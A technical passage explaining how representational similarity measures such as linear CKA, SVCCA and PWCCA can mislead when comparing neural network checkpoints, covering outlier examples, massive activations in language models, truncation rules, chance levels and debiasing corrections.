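$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{2000}{\sqrt{2000^2+c^4}}$$

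The added term is as large as K when the example moves about 45 typical norms (c² = 2,000). CKA is then 1/√2, or about 0.7. Moving an example by ten typical norms barely affects the score, so a single outlier matters only if it is extreme.

Outliers can also make CKA too high, but only if they are present in both checkpoints. Suppose the same example lies at a distance of d typical norms in each, and the Gram matrices of the remaining examples do not overlap, so nothing else the layer encoded at the first checkpoint survives at the second. The numerator of CKA is then d⁴ and the denominator is d⁴ + 2000². For d = 100, CKA is 10⁸ / (1.04 × 10⁸), or 0.96.

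| Distance of the example, in typical norms | CKA if only one checkpoint has the outlier and the rest is identical | CKA if both have it and the rest is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 45 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.998 |

The Procrustes overlap is again less extreme than CKA. When the outlier's norm is 100 times the typical norm, the overlap is about 0.71 if only one checkpoint has the outlier and 0.50 if both do.

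Outliers that shift in the same direction can move much less and still affect CKA as much as a single outlier. If 100 of the 10,000 examples shift together, the added term is about 99 times as large as it is for one example, so it matches K in size when each example moves 4.5 typical norms instead of 45. A group of 100 at ten typical norms produces the same CKA of 0.96 as a single example at 100.

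### Moving cubes and classes

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a unit cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube in a random direction. The points within each cube kept their relative positions and the cubes stayed separate, yet linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for this design. A modest shift is enough to lower CKA because half of the data moves. By the same calculation as above, a shift of 5 units brings CKA down to about 0.5, and this is less than the distance of about 9 units between a typical point and its cube's center.

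Their second test used a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They took the activations of 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output and fitted a linear classifier, which got about 91% of them right. They then moved the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA with the original activations dropped to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of just one image also lowered CKA, but only at distances they described as relatively high.

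Nonlinear kernels offered little protection. With a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, the similarity of two points falls with distance at a rate set by a bandwidth. In the two-cube test, RBF CKA dropped much like linear CKA when the bandwidth was the median distance between points or half of it. It stayed unchanged at a fifth of the median, but Davari and colleagues consider that setting much less informative because it captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships. Their concern applies here because distances between random points in 1,000 dimensions are nearly equal, and at that bandwidth two points a median distance apart have a similarity of about 4 in a million. Each point is then similar only to itself, so two such Gram matrices match regardless of what the points encode.

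*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) repeated the test with two uniform clouds of points. CKA fell as the clouds moved apart, and in this version a smaller bandwidth didn't prevent the drop. SVCCA stayed at its maximum throughout. The paper's own measure, which compares only each point's nearest neighbours, settled at a constant, higher value. The paper also cites a theorem that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows, which explains why RBF CKA with a wide kernel has the same weakness as linear CKA.

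It is debatable whether the drop is an error, since the distance between the cubes did change and CKA is meant to register changes in layout. The drop misleads researchers who read it as a loss of information or function. Davari and colleagues write that they do not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA, and that some of the problematic shifts do not necessarily arise in many applications. They added the shifts in these experiments by hand, but they argue that such shifts can occur naturally. When they trained a network to produce chosen CKA values, it did so partly by displacing a group of examples from one class. They advise using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity that the measure captures.

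### Dominant images and block structure

The effect occurs naturally in large image networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) compared all pairs of layers within a network and found that very wide or very deep networks contain long runs of consecutive layers with high CKA to one another. These runs look like bright squares on a heatmap, a pattern known as block structure. The layers inside a block shared a dominant first principal component, and removing it nearly eliminated the block.

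Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced that component to a small group of images. Most images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one network, but they had white backgrounds in another network of the same design trained from a different seed. Solid blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while solid white images had much less effect.

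Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these images caused the blocks by leaving them out and computing CKA again. Without the most dominant 10% of images, the block structure disappeared in all three training runs of a 164-layer network. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The blocks also disappeared with the other kernels they tried. So the high CKA between these layers was little evidence of how the layers represented the other 90% to 99% of the images.

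Their training experiment shows that the heatmap can settle early while the layers keep changing. They trained a 110-layer network for 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, and drew the heatmap at many points during training. Some block structure was visible after the first epoch, and the heatmap changed little after epoch 20. But the layers inside the blocks still differed considerably from their final state, especially in the first half of training, and the dominant images kept changing. One image that was dominant at the end had a value along the first component that fell sharply at exactly the epochs when the layers diverged from their final state.

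A researcher who looked only at the heatmaps would conclude that the network's representations had settled by epoch 20. The comparison with the final checkpoint suggests that they stabilized much later. But while a few dominant images can raise CKA in the heatmaps, a change in which images dominate can sharply lower CKA with the final checkpoint, even if the network represents most images as it did before. Repeating the comparison without the images that dominate at either checkpoint would show whether the representations of most images had changed.

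Block structure appears in networks that are large relative to their training set. Nguyen and colleagues note that language models need separate study because their datasets are far larger. Penalizing the first principal component whenever it held more than 20% of the variance removed the block structure without reducing accuracy.

### Massive activations in language models

In language models, the outlying examples are usually tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found single activations far larger than all others. They loosely define an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median of the layer's activations. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a short sentence met this definition. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

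Unlike outlier dimensions, massive activations occur on only a few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, these are the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only on the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". Sun and colleagues found no overlap between massive activations and outlier dimensions in either LLaMA2 model.

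The values of the massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Replacing the massive activations with their averages left accuracy on a set of standard tests at 68.9%, whereas setting them to zero cut it to 36.8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as fixed biases that the model needs but that carry no information about the input.

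Later studies explain why the first token is so consistent. A token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first one attends only to itself. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to the first token in every prompt, which pushes it towards the direction that triggers a massive activation. The effect appeared in nearly all the models tested, whatever the first token was. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the jump in size happens in one layer, where the first token's activations grow to hundreds or thousands of times those of other tokens. At such ratios, a single token can dominate CKA even when 10,000 others are included in the calculation.

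Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a related result for the activations of one text. The largest squared singular value is at least the squared norm of the first token. If a text has 1,000 tokens and the first has 100 times the norm of each other token, one component holds at least 91% of the total squared norm. The theorem is for uncentered activations, but centering changes little here, because it moves the extreme token by only a thousandth of its length. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured activations were close to rank one, consistent with the theorem.

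### When they appear, and what they do to a CKA curve

Massive activations develop during training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed Pythia 410M and 6.9B from step 1 to step 143,000 and found that the first token's norm began to rise sharply at around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained small LLaMA-style models for 20,000 steps and found that strong attention to the first token, which usually accompanies its large norm, emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

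Massive activations continue to change in size after that. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models. None had massive activations at the start. In the middle layers, the ratio was still rising at the last training step. In the first few and last few layers, it usually peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. At the end of training, the ratio was 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 in Pythia-12B, but only 83 in Pythia-14M.

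Including first tokens in a comparison can bring CKA close to 1 or close to 0. Suppose the data are 100 passages of 100 tokens each, so 100 of the 10,000 rows are first tokens. Suppose also that the ordinary tokens again have a participation ratio of 25, and that in a middle layer the first tokens end up at nearly the same point, 100 typical norms away. Any two checkpoints with this cluster have a CKA above 0.999, even if they represent the other 9,900 tokens in unrelated ways. CKA can be very low between the final checkpoint and one from before the cluster formed. If the first tokens already shared a vector of typical norm in the earlier checkpoint, the theorem gives 0.01/0.99 × 1 × 5, or about 0.05, even if the representations of the other 9,900 tokens never changed.

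A plot of similarity to the final checkpoint would therefore jump from about 0.05 to nearly 1 when the massive activations appear, and then stay flat. In Pythia this would happen soon after step 1,000, so the layer would appear to settle in the first 1% of training, regardless of how the representations of ordinary tokens changed. The continued growth of the massive activations wouldn't affect the plateau, because normalization removes the cluster's size once it dominates both Gram matrices.

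The artefact would also vary with depth. In Pythia 410M, the first token's norm jumps at layer 5 for every input, so earlier layers would not show the artefact. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations shrink again in the last few layers. In a layer-by-layer comparison, the middle layers could then appear to settle early and abruptly for a reason unrelated to how they process words.

How much this affects a given study depends on token selection and tokenizer settings, which are easy to overlook. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) computes linear CKA on activation vectors stacked from the non-padding token positions of its texts. This excludes padding but does not by itself exclude first tokens. Many models also place a beginning-of-sequence marker before the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive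 activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models only when the input included this marker. In the Gemma-3 models, they were present without it but much smaller.

Where a researcher records the activations also matters. The large norms are in the residual stream. The normalization step at the start of each block divides every token's vector by its own size, so afterwards a first token's vector can still differ in direction but is no longer 100 times as long as the others.

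A simple remedy is to leave out the first position. This loses little information about the text, since the values there are almost constant, but it hides whether a checkpoint has formed the constant that the finished model depends on. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) left out the first position after averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random pairs. In models such as Mixtral, some punctuation and function words also have massive activations, and these remain in the data. Checking the norm of every row would find them too.

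Averaging over tokens before computing CKA can still leave outlying examples when the texts differ in length. If the first token has the same large activation in every text, it adds that activation divided by the text's length to each average. Centering removes this contribution when all the texts are equally long, but otherwise short texts end up far from long ones. Two checkpoints can then receive a high CKA largely because each text had the same length at both checkpoints.

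## What SVCCA keeps, discards and cannot see

Outlier tokens can dominate SVCCA too, because its first step selects directions by their variance. In the example of 100 passages whose first tokens lie 100 typical norms away, the cluster of first tokens accounts for 99.0% of the variance. With the usual 99% threshold, SVCCA then keeps only the direction that separates first tokens from the others. Like CKA, it gives any two checkpoints with this cluster a score close to 1.

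Truncation can have the same effect without any outlying examples, and the steps that follow it can hide changes as well.

### Truncation depends on the variances

Truncation removes what Raghu and colleagues took to be noise, and it also helps keep CCA numerically stable. Kornblith and colleagues point out that small disturbances can change the result of CCA considerably when a layer's variances span a very wide range.

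If a layer has one direction of variance 4,950 and 500 directions of variance 0.1 each, the total variance is 5,000. The large direction alone explains 99% of it, so SVCCA discards the other 500. If both checkpoints have these variances, SVCCA keeps one direction from each, and the score is the single correlation between them. Changes in the other 500 directions don't affect the score.

The number of directions kept can also change during training. Suppose the large direction grows while each small one keeps a variance of 0.1. The last column gives the score for two checkpoints that have the same variances, where training has left the large direction intact but replaced all 500 small ones with unrelated directions. As before, the scores assume enough inputs that unrelated directions don't correlate by chance.

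| Variance of the large direction | Its share of the variance | Directions kept | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 496 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 491 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 95.2% | 396 | 0.003 |
| 4,000 | 98.8% | 96 | 0.01 |
| 4,900 | 99.0% (just under) | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4,950 | 99.0% | 1 | 1.00 |

A 1% increase in one variance, from 4,900 to 4,950, raises the score from 0.17 to 1.00, even though the same 500 directions changed in both cases. The jump would be smaller in a layer whose variances decrease gradually.

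A plot of similarity to the final checkpoint can also mislead if the final checkpoint keeps only one direction. Every score on the curve is then a single correlation, which measures how well a weighted sum of the earlier checkpoint's kept directions reproduces that final direction. An early checkpoint that keeps 496 directions scores 1 if the final direction is among them, however weak it was at the time. The curve could stay at 1 from early in training while the other 500 directions kept changing. With so many directions to combine, a good fit can also arise by chance if there are few inputs.

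The outcome depends on the exact truncation rule as well. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten components of each representation instead of a share of the variance. For the layer with a variance of 4,950, the table compares this rule with the two versions of the 99% rule in the original SVCCA paper and with no truncation, after training has replaced all the small directions:

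| Rule | Directions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the variance | 1 | 1.00 |
| Top ten components | 10 | 0.10 |
| 99% of the summed singular values | 494 | 0.002 |
| No truncation | 501 | 0.002 |

An experiment by Kornblith and colleagues isolates the effect of truncation in trained networks. They matched layers across separately trained Transformer encoders, using activations from before and after a step that multiplies each neuron by a learned factor. This scaling does not affect CCA's correlations, so mean CCA's accuracy was 85.3% both times. SVCCA's accuracy, with correlations averaged the same way, rose from 78.2% to 83.0%, so the scaling must have changed which directions truncation kept.

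The 99% rule can also fail to remove noise. Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial representations with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Each pair shared a varying number of signal directions, and the remaining directions were weak, independent noise. When only 20 directions carry signal, the 180 noise directions together hold far more than 1% of the variance, so truncation keeps most of them. SVCCA came closer to the true overlap than untruncated CCA did, but still underestimated it when there were few signal directions.

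In *SVCCA*, Raghu and colleagues found that an image classifier kept nearly all of its accuracy when they restricted a 512-neuron layer to 25 directions. However, they chose those directions by comparing two networks, not by variance alone. A conference reviewer of the paper asked for a baseline using the principal components of a single network, which would have tested more directly whether high-variance directions are enough.

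### Every kept direction counts equally

Once a direction passes the cutoff, its variance no longer affects the SVCCA score. Suppose a layer has 10 strong directions with a variance of 9 each and 100 weak ones with a variance of 0.1 each. The strong directions hold 90% of the variance, and SVCCA keeps them along with 90 of the weak ones. If the strong directions stay the same and unrelated directions replace all the weak ones, the SVCCA score is 10/100, or 0.10, while the CKA score is 0.999.

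Whether the weak directions contain noise or features determines which number is more useful, as in the earlier example with 500 small directions. If they contain only noise, SVCCA makes a stable layer look almost completely changed.

Equal weighting can therefore make a layer appear to settle later than it does, and truncation to a few directions can make it appear to settle earlier. The reviewer of *SVCCA* noted that the correlations in its training plots seemed relatively low until the very end, when they jumped to 1, and suspected noise in the training of the top layers. The final value has to be 1, but averaging over many drifting directions would produce the low values before it.

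### When a direction changes only in scale

In the earlier outlier example, one direction's variance grows from 0.1 to 50 while mean CCA stays at 1. SVCCA also stays at 1 as long as the subspace it keeps doesn't change.

This is a fault if the question is whether a feature has become dominant. The growing direction goes from 0.2% of the variance to half, so it now largely determines which inputs lie close together. If the next layer's weights have stayed the same, the signal it receives from this direction is also about 22 times as strong. A researcher who relied on SVCCA would conclude that the representation had not changed.

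Kornblith and colleagues found a real pattern of this kind in encoders that alternate between attention sublayers, which combine information across tokens, and feed-forward sublayers, which process each token separately. The activations entering the two kinds of sublayer differ in scale, consistently across separately trained networks. CKA shows this difference as a checkerboard on a heatmap of layer similarities, but CCA cannot detect it.

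Ignoring scale is useful when the next operation would remove a change in scale anyway. Batch normalization, for example, rescales each neuron to a standard spread. In *SVCCA*, Raghu and colleagues found nearly perfect similarity between batch normalization layers and the layers before them. They attribute the slight shortfall to truncation, which keeps only the directions that make up 99% of the variance, because rescaling changes which directions those are.

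A canonical correlation of 1 shows only that the next layer could undo the change. For two checkpoints of one run, a researcher can check whether it did by looking at the next layer's weights.

The choice of measure can affect conclusions about unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget selected data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned models with a reference model retrained without that data. The unlearned models look more similar to the reference under SVCCA with the plain mean than under CKA. SVCCA's insensitivity to scale may contribute to this gap, but SVCCA also differs from CKA in truncating some directions and weighting the rest equally.

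### Stable and unstable directions during training

Morcos and colleagues objected to SVCCA's equal weighting because they suspected that networks don't need all of a layer's directions. They tested this on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on recurrent language models trained on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2.

Morcos and colleagues first compared a layer at many points in training with its final state and plotted all the canonical correlations in order, without averaging them. When a network's performance had almost reached its final level, many correlations were still well below their final values. They took this as a sign that the directions with these low correlations might be noise.

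They then tested whether directions that settle early stay settled. They ran CCA between an early checkpoint and one from the midpoint of training, and selected the 100 directions of the early checkpoint that correlated best with the midpoint and the 100 that correlated worst. Then they compared each group with the layer at other times. The best 100 remained stable through training, while the worst 100 quickly became uncorrelated with later states.

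The selection guarantees a gap at the midpoint, so the informative comparisons are at the other checkpoints, especially those after the midpoint, where the stable group could have drifted away but did not. They are good evidence that some directions present early in training persist while others in the same layer disappear.

The evidence that the unstable directions are noise is weaker. Morcos and colleagues inferred this because those directions kept changing after performance levelled off, but did not remove them to see whether performance fell. Overall accuracy can also level off while a network is still learning features that matter for only a few inputs.

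### How PWCCA weights the correlations

Morcos and colleagues based PWCCA's weights on the hypothesis that directions matter more when they account for more of the neurons' activations. The training experiment doesn't test this directly, because it sorted directions by how well they persisted, not by how much activation they accounted for.

They support the weighting with other comparisons. On the artificial data, PWCCA was largely unaffected by the number of noise directions, although the noise was weak by design. Networks trained on correct labels became more similar to one another in their last two layers under PWCCA, but not under unweighted CCA. Removing the weights also noticeably changed the order in which layers appeared to settle in a deeper recurrent network trained on WikiText-2. Ding and colleagues later found that PWCCA did far better in their tests than the mean or the mean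 squared correlation.

A direction's weight depends on how its activity is distributed over neurons. If the direction consists of a single neuron, its weight is proportional to that neuron's standard deviation. If the same variance is spread evenly over 100 neurons, each has a tenth of that standard deviation along the direction, so their sum gives a weight ten times as large.

In the layer with 10 strong and 100 weak directions, replacing the weak directions gives a PWCCA score without truncation of 0.49 if every canonical direction is a single neuron, but 0.09 if each weak direction is an even mixture of 100 neurons. PWCCA may therefore do little to emphasize strong directions in transformers whose variance is concentrated in a few outlier neurons.

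Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the dot products in the weights and the correlations turns PWCCA into the linear regression measure, which removes this dependence. In the same example, linear regression gives 0.90 however the directions are spread over neurons.

PWCCA also depends on which checkpoint supplies the weights. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, each with a variance of 1. By a later checkpoint, the first neuron has an unrelated pattern with a variance of 100, and the second is unchanged. The canonical correlations are 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. The earlier checkpoint weights them equally, which gives a score of 0.50, whereas the later one weights them 10 and 1, which gives 0.09. The earlier checkpoint's weights therefore understate the change when a strong new feature appears. When plotting similarity to the final checkpoint, using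 that checkpoint's weights has the advantage of basing the weights for every point on the same activations.

### From a list of correlations to one number

The choice of summary can reverse a ranking even when the correlations are the same. The table compares the mean of the correlations, the mean of their squares and the sum of their Fisher z-transforms (inverse hyperbolic tangents).

| Canonical correlations | Mean | Mean of squares | Sum of Fisher z values |
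|---|---|---|---|
| 10 directions at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 6.9 |
| 5 directions at 0.98 and 5 at 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 12.0 |
| 20 directions at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 13.9 |

The mean ranks the first case above the second. The mean of squares reverses this order because squaring favours a few strong matches over many moderate ones. Squaring also shrinks the contribution of weak correlations that may be due to chance. If a layer moves from the first pattern to the second during training, its SVCCA curve falls under the mean and rises under the mean of squares.

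In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the Fisher version to compare attention heads, the parallel units within a transformer's attention sublayers. They keep 99% of each head's variance, run CCA on every pair of heads within a model and link the 25% of pairs with the highest scores. They use a small-world index to measure how far the graph combines tight local clusters with short paths between heads. Across seven Pythia-6.9B checkpoints from step 4,000 to step 143,000, this index rose as the model's prediction error on reasoning questions fell.

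As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the sum depends on both the number of directions kept and the strength of the correlations. Doubling the number of directions with a correlation of 0.6 doubles the score. If training spreads the heads' variance over more directions, it could therefore change which heads are linked, even if the typical correlation between them stays the same. The transform also becomes infinite at a correlation of 1, so the method caps each correlation just below that. A perfect match adds 3.8 to the sum if the cap is 0.999 and 7.3 if it is 0.999999.

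### What a study has to report

A measure's name isn't enough to reproduce a score. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) compared CKA implementations from five code repositories and found that versions with the same name could give different scores. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a Python package that collects existing implementations under a common naming system.

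A study that uses SVCCA needs to report the truncation rule, whether the threshold applies to variances or singular values, and how many directions SVCCA kept at each checkpoint. It also needs to report the summary statistic and any cap on the correlations. The number of directions is especially useful when the score is plotted over training, because a sudden change in that number can explain a jump in the score.

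*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) finds no consensus on which CCA variant to prefer and chooses PWCCA because it has no additional settings. But papers differ on whether to truncate before applying PWCCA, so PWCCA results also need a description of this step. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) applies PWCCA without truncation, whereas Morcos and colleagues removed low-variance noise in their comparison of true and random labels.

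Descriptions of the weights differ too. Morcos and colleagues calculate them from the neurons' activations, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes each weight as the sum of the absolute values of the canonical direction over the inputs. If the direction has unit length, as in the original definition, that sum depends on the shape of the distribution of its values, not on how much activation the direction accounts for. Directions with similarly shaped distributions would then get nearly equal weights, and the score would be close to the unweighted mean that PWCCA was meant to replace. A study should therefore report the formula for the weights and the checkpoint they come from.

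## How the number and choice of inputs change the scores

With too few inputs, unrelated directions can correlate by chance, so even unrelated representations can get a high score. The examples so far assumed enough inputs to avoid this. But adding inputs doesn't always prevent misleadingly high scores, because inputs that resemble one another can produce similar Gram matrices whatever a network has learned. Either effect can make a layer look stable between two checkpoints even if it has changed.

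### When a layer has as many dimensions as inputs

CCA fails completely once the rank of a representation, its number of independent directions, reaches the number of inputs. This follows from the theorem by Kornblith and colleagues mentioned earlier, which has a short proof. Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs, each with p neurons, where p is at least n. Suppose both have rank n, the highest possible. Adding p − n suitable rows to each matrix gives two square, invertible matrices, X′ and Y′. The matrix

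$$A=X'^{-1}Y'$$

is then invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y, so any measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives X and Y the same score.

Centering the activations on n inputs limits their rank to n − 1. If two representations both reach that rank, any centered pattern of values over the inputs can be produced by a weighted combination of neurons in either one. Every direction in one representation is therefore perfectly correlated with a direction in the other, and all the canonical correlations are 1. For example, CCA would give a score of 1 to any two checkpoints of a 4,096-neuron layer whose centered activations on 4,000 tokens have rank 3,999. SVCCA avoids this only if truncation removes enough directions.

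Two unrelated layers can have perfect canonical correlations even before their rank reaches the limit set by the number of inputs. For example, two layers of 768 neurons, recorded on 1,000 inputs, each span 768 of the 999 available dimensions. These subspaces must share at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 dimensions, so at least 537 of the 768 canonical correlations are exactly 1.

### Scores that unrelated representations get by chance

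The chance level of CCA follows from the same geometry. The mean squared correlation is the average share of each direction in X that lies within the space spanned by Y. If Y spans p of the n − 1 available dimensions at random, that share is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\overline{\rho^2}\right]=\frac{p}{n-1}$$

For two independent random representations with 500 directions each, measured on 1,000 inputs, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is 500/999, or about 0.5. The mean of the unsquared correlations is higher, about 0.64, and more than a quarter of the individual correlations exceed 0.9.

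For SVCCA, p is the number of directions kept from whichever representation keeps more. In the earlier example, where the final checkpoint keeps one direction and the early checkpoint keeps 496, the single correlation would be about 0.70 by chance on 1,000 inputs.

CKA has a chance level because every input is similar to itself. Suppose two unrelated representations are isotropic, meaning that they have the same variance in every direction, here 1. Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is an input's squared length, about p. The other entries average 0 and have a variance of about p. When the two Gram matrices are multiplied entry by entry, the products off the diagonal average out, but the n products on the diagonal add up to about np². The squared Frobenius norm of each matrix is about np² from the diagonal plus n²p from the other entries, so

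$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p}=\frac{p}{n+p}$$

With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, CKA is 0.80 even when the representations have nothing in common, so partial changes score between 0.80 and 1. If training replaces half of the directions, CKA is 0.90 on these 1,000 inputs, compared with 0.50 on an unlimited number.

Trained layers rarely have equal variance in all directions. When the variances differ, the participation ratio replaces p in the formula, so the chance level of CKA is much lower in a layer with a few dominant directions. The table lists chance levels for unrelated layers with 500 directions.

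| Inputs | Mean squared canonical correlation | Mean canonical correlation | CKA, equal variances | CKA, participation ratio of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The SVCCA score is usually the mean correlation, whose chance level falls only as the inverse square root of the number of inputs. CKA's chance level can change during training as the participation ratio changes. Standardizing the neurons usually raises this ratio because it spreads the variance more evenly.

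### Debiased CKA

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this bias on random numbers and on brain recordings. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 columns. Uncorrected CKA rose with the number of columns. The formula above, adapted for unequal widths, predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. Debiased CKA stayed near zero.

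They then compared image networks with human visual cortex responses to 720 images. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so the responses no longer matched the images. Shuffling lowered uncorrected CKA only slightly, and in some brain regions not at all. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled responses and, in several regions, small but positive for the unshuffled ones.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that uncorrected CKA responds partly to a general structure of brain data, which shuffling preserves. The chance level offers a simpler explanation. If r_X and r_Y are the participation ratios measured on the same n inputs, the average CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly

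$$\frac{\sqrt{r_X\,r_Y}}{n-1}$$

Shuffling doesn't change the participation ratios, so this part of the score remains. The formula also gives the chance level for two checkpoints without shuffling.

Debiased CKA removes the products of inputs with themselves. It sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix K to zero and then centers the other entries with adjusted denominators:

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{\sum_l K_{il}}{n-2}-\frac{\sum_k K_{kj}}{n-2}+\frac{\sum_{k,l}K_{kl}}{(n-1)(n-2)}\quad(i\neq j),\qquad \tilde K_{ii}=0$$

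The score is the normalized overlap of the two adjusted matrices, as in ordinary CKA. It can range from −1 to 1. Unrelated representations score around zero, often slightly below it, with a standard deviation of about 1.4/n for n inputs. That is about 0.07 for 20 inputs and negligible for 1,000.

The correction accounts only for the number of inputs, not for the influence of high-variance directions or outlying examples. It also assumes that the inputs are independent. If the same input appears twice, its two rows match each other in both checkpoints just as a row matches itself, but this match stays in the score because it lies off the diagonal. Neighbouring pixel positions or repeated words can have a similar effect.

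### Similar inputs can give similar Gram matrices

A layer with random weights roughly preserves which inputs are close together. If the layer multiplies its inputs X by a matrix W of independent random weights, its Gram matrix is XWWᵀXᵀ. With many neurons, WWᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the layer's Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the inputs' own, XXᵀ. For two such layers with independently drawn weights and an unlimited number of inputs,

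$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{p}{p+r+1}$$

where p is now the number of neurons and r the participation ratio of the inputs. With 768 neurons and a participation ratio of 25, CKA is 0.97. Debiasing doesn't lower this score, because the two layers really do arrange the inputs in much the same way. CCA is no safer. If each layer has at least as many neurons as the inputs have dimensions, random weights almost always give two representations that are linear maps of each other, and every correlation is 1.

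Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the similarity among inputs as a confounder, an outside factor that makes two things look related. They estimate how much of a layer's Gram matrix K a multiple of the input Gram matrix K⁰ can explain, and subtract it:

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle}$$

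The angle brackets stand for the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Subtraction can leave negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix can't have, so these are removed and the rest are rescaled before CKA is computed. The corrected score is still invariant to rotation and uniform scaling.

In their first demonstration, Cui and colleagues made two "random" networks by adding strong, independent noise to every weight of a pre-trained image network, ResNet-18. The first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, even though the second pair should have shared more learned features. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair 0.72. But this comparison used only 20 images, so the small sample may explain part of the high uncorrected scores. With 20 inputs and a measured participation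 ratio of 10, even unrelated representations would have an average CKA of 0.53.

A larger test supports the correction for lower layers. Cui and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and checked whether each was significantly more similar to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, than random networks were to one another. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 passed with corrected CKA. With ordinary CKA, none passed when the random networks came from adding noise, and 28% passed when they came from shuffling the weights. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% passed with either version. Cui and colleagues suggest that upper layers trained on such different images may really differ, but also note that their linear correction may suit upper layers less well.

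Subtracting the input similarity changes what CKA measures between two checkpoints. A lower layer that keeps the arrangement of its inputs throughout training is stable, and ordinary CKA correctly gives it a high score. Corrected CKA compares what the layer adds to that arrangement, which is closer to the subject of most claims about learned representations.

### Categories and datasets

Inputs from several categories raise a similar problem in upper layers. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that agreement about categories dominates when the input set contains many of them. The models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA with one another, which the paper interprets as a sign that they can't represent much beyond the categories. Using only images of dog breeds revealed disagreements between network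 designs that the wider set had hidden.

The formula for CKA shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of a layer's variance separates ten categories, spread evenly over nine directions, and the other half distinguishes images within categories, spread evenly over 500. If training replaces all 500, CKA between the layer before and after the change is 0.98 on images from all ten categories. On images from a single category it is 0, because only the replaced directions vary. A network that learns broad categories first could therefore reach a high CKA with its final state long before it learns most of the finer distinctions. The paper says that restricting the images to dogs removes the categorical signal entirely, but a network could still group the images by breed.

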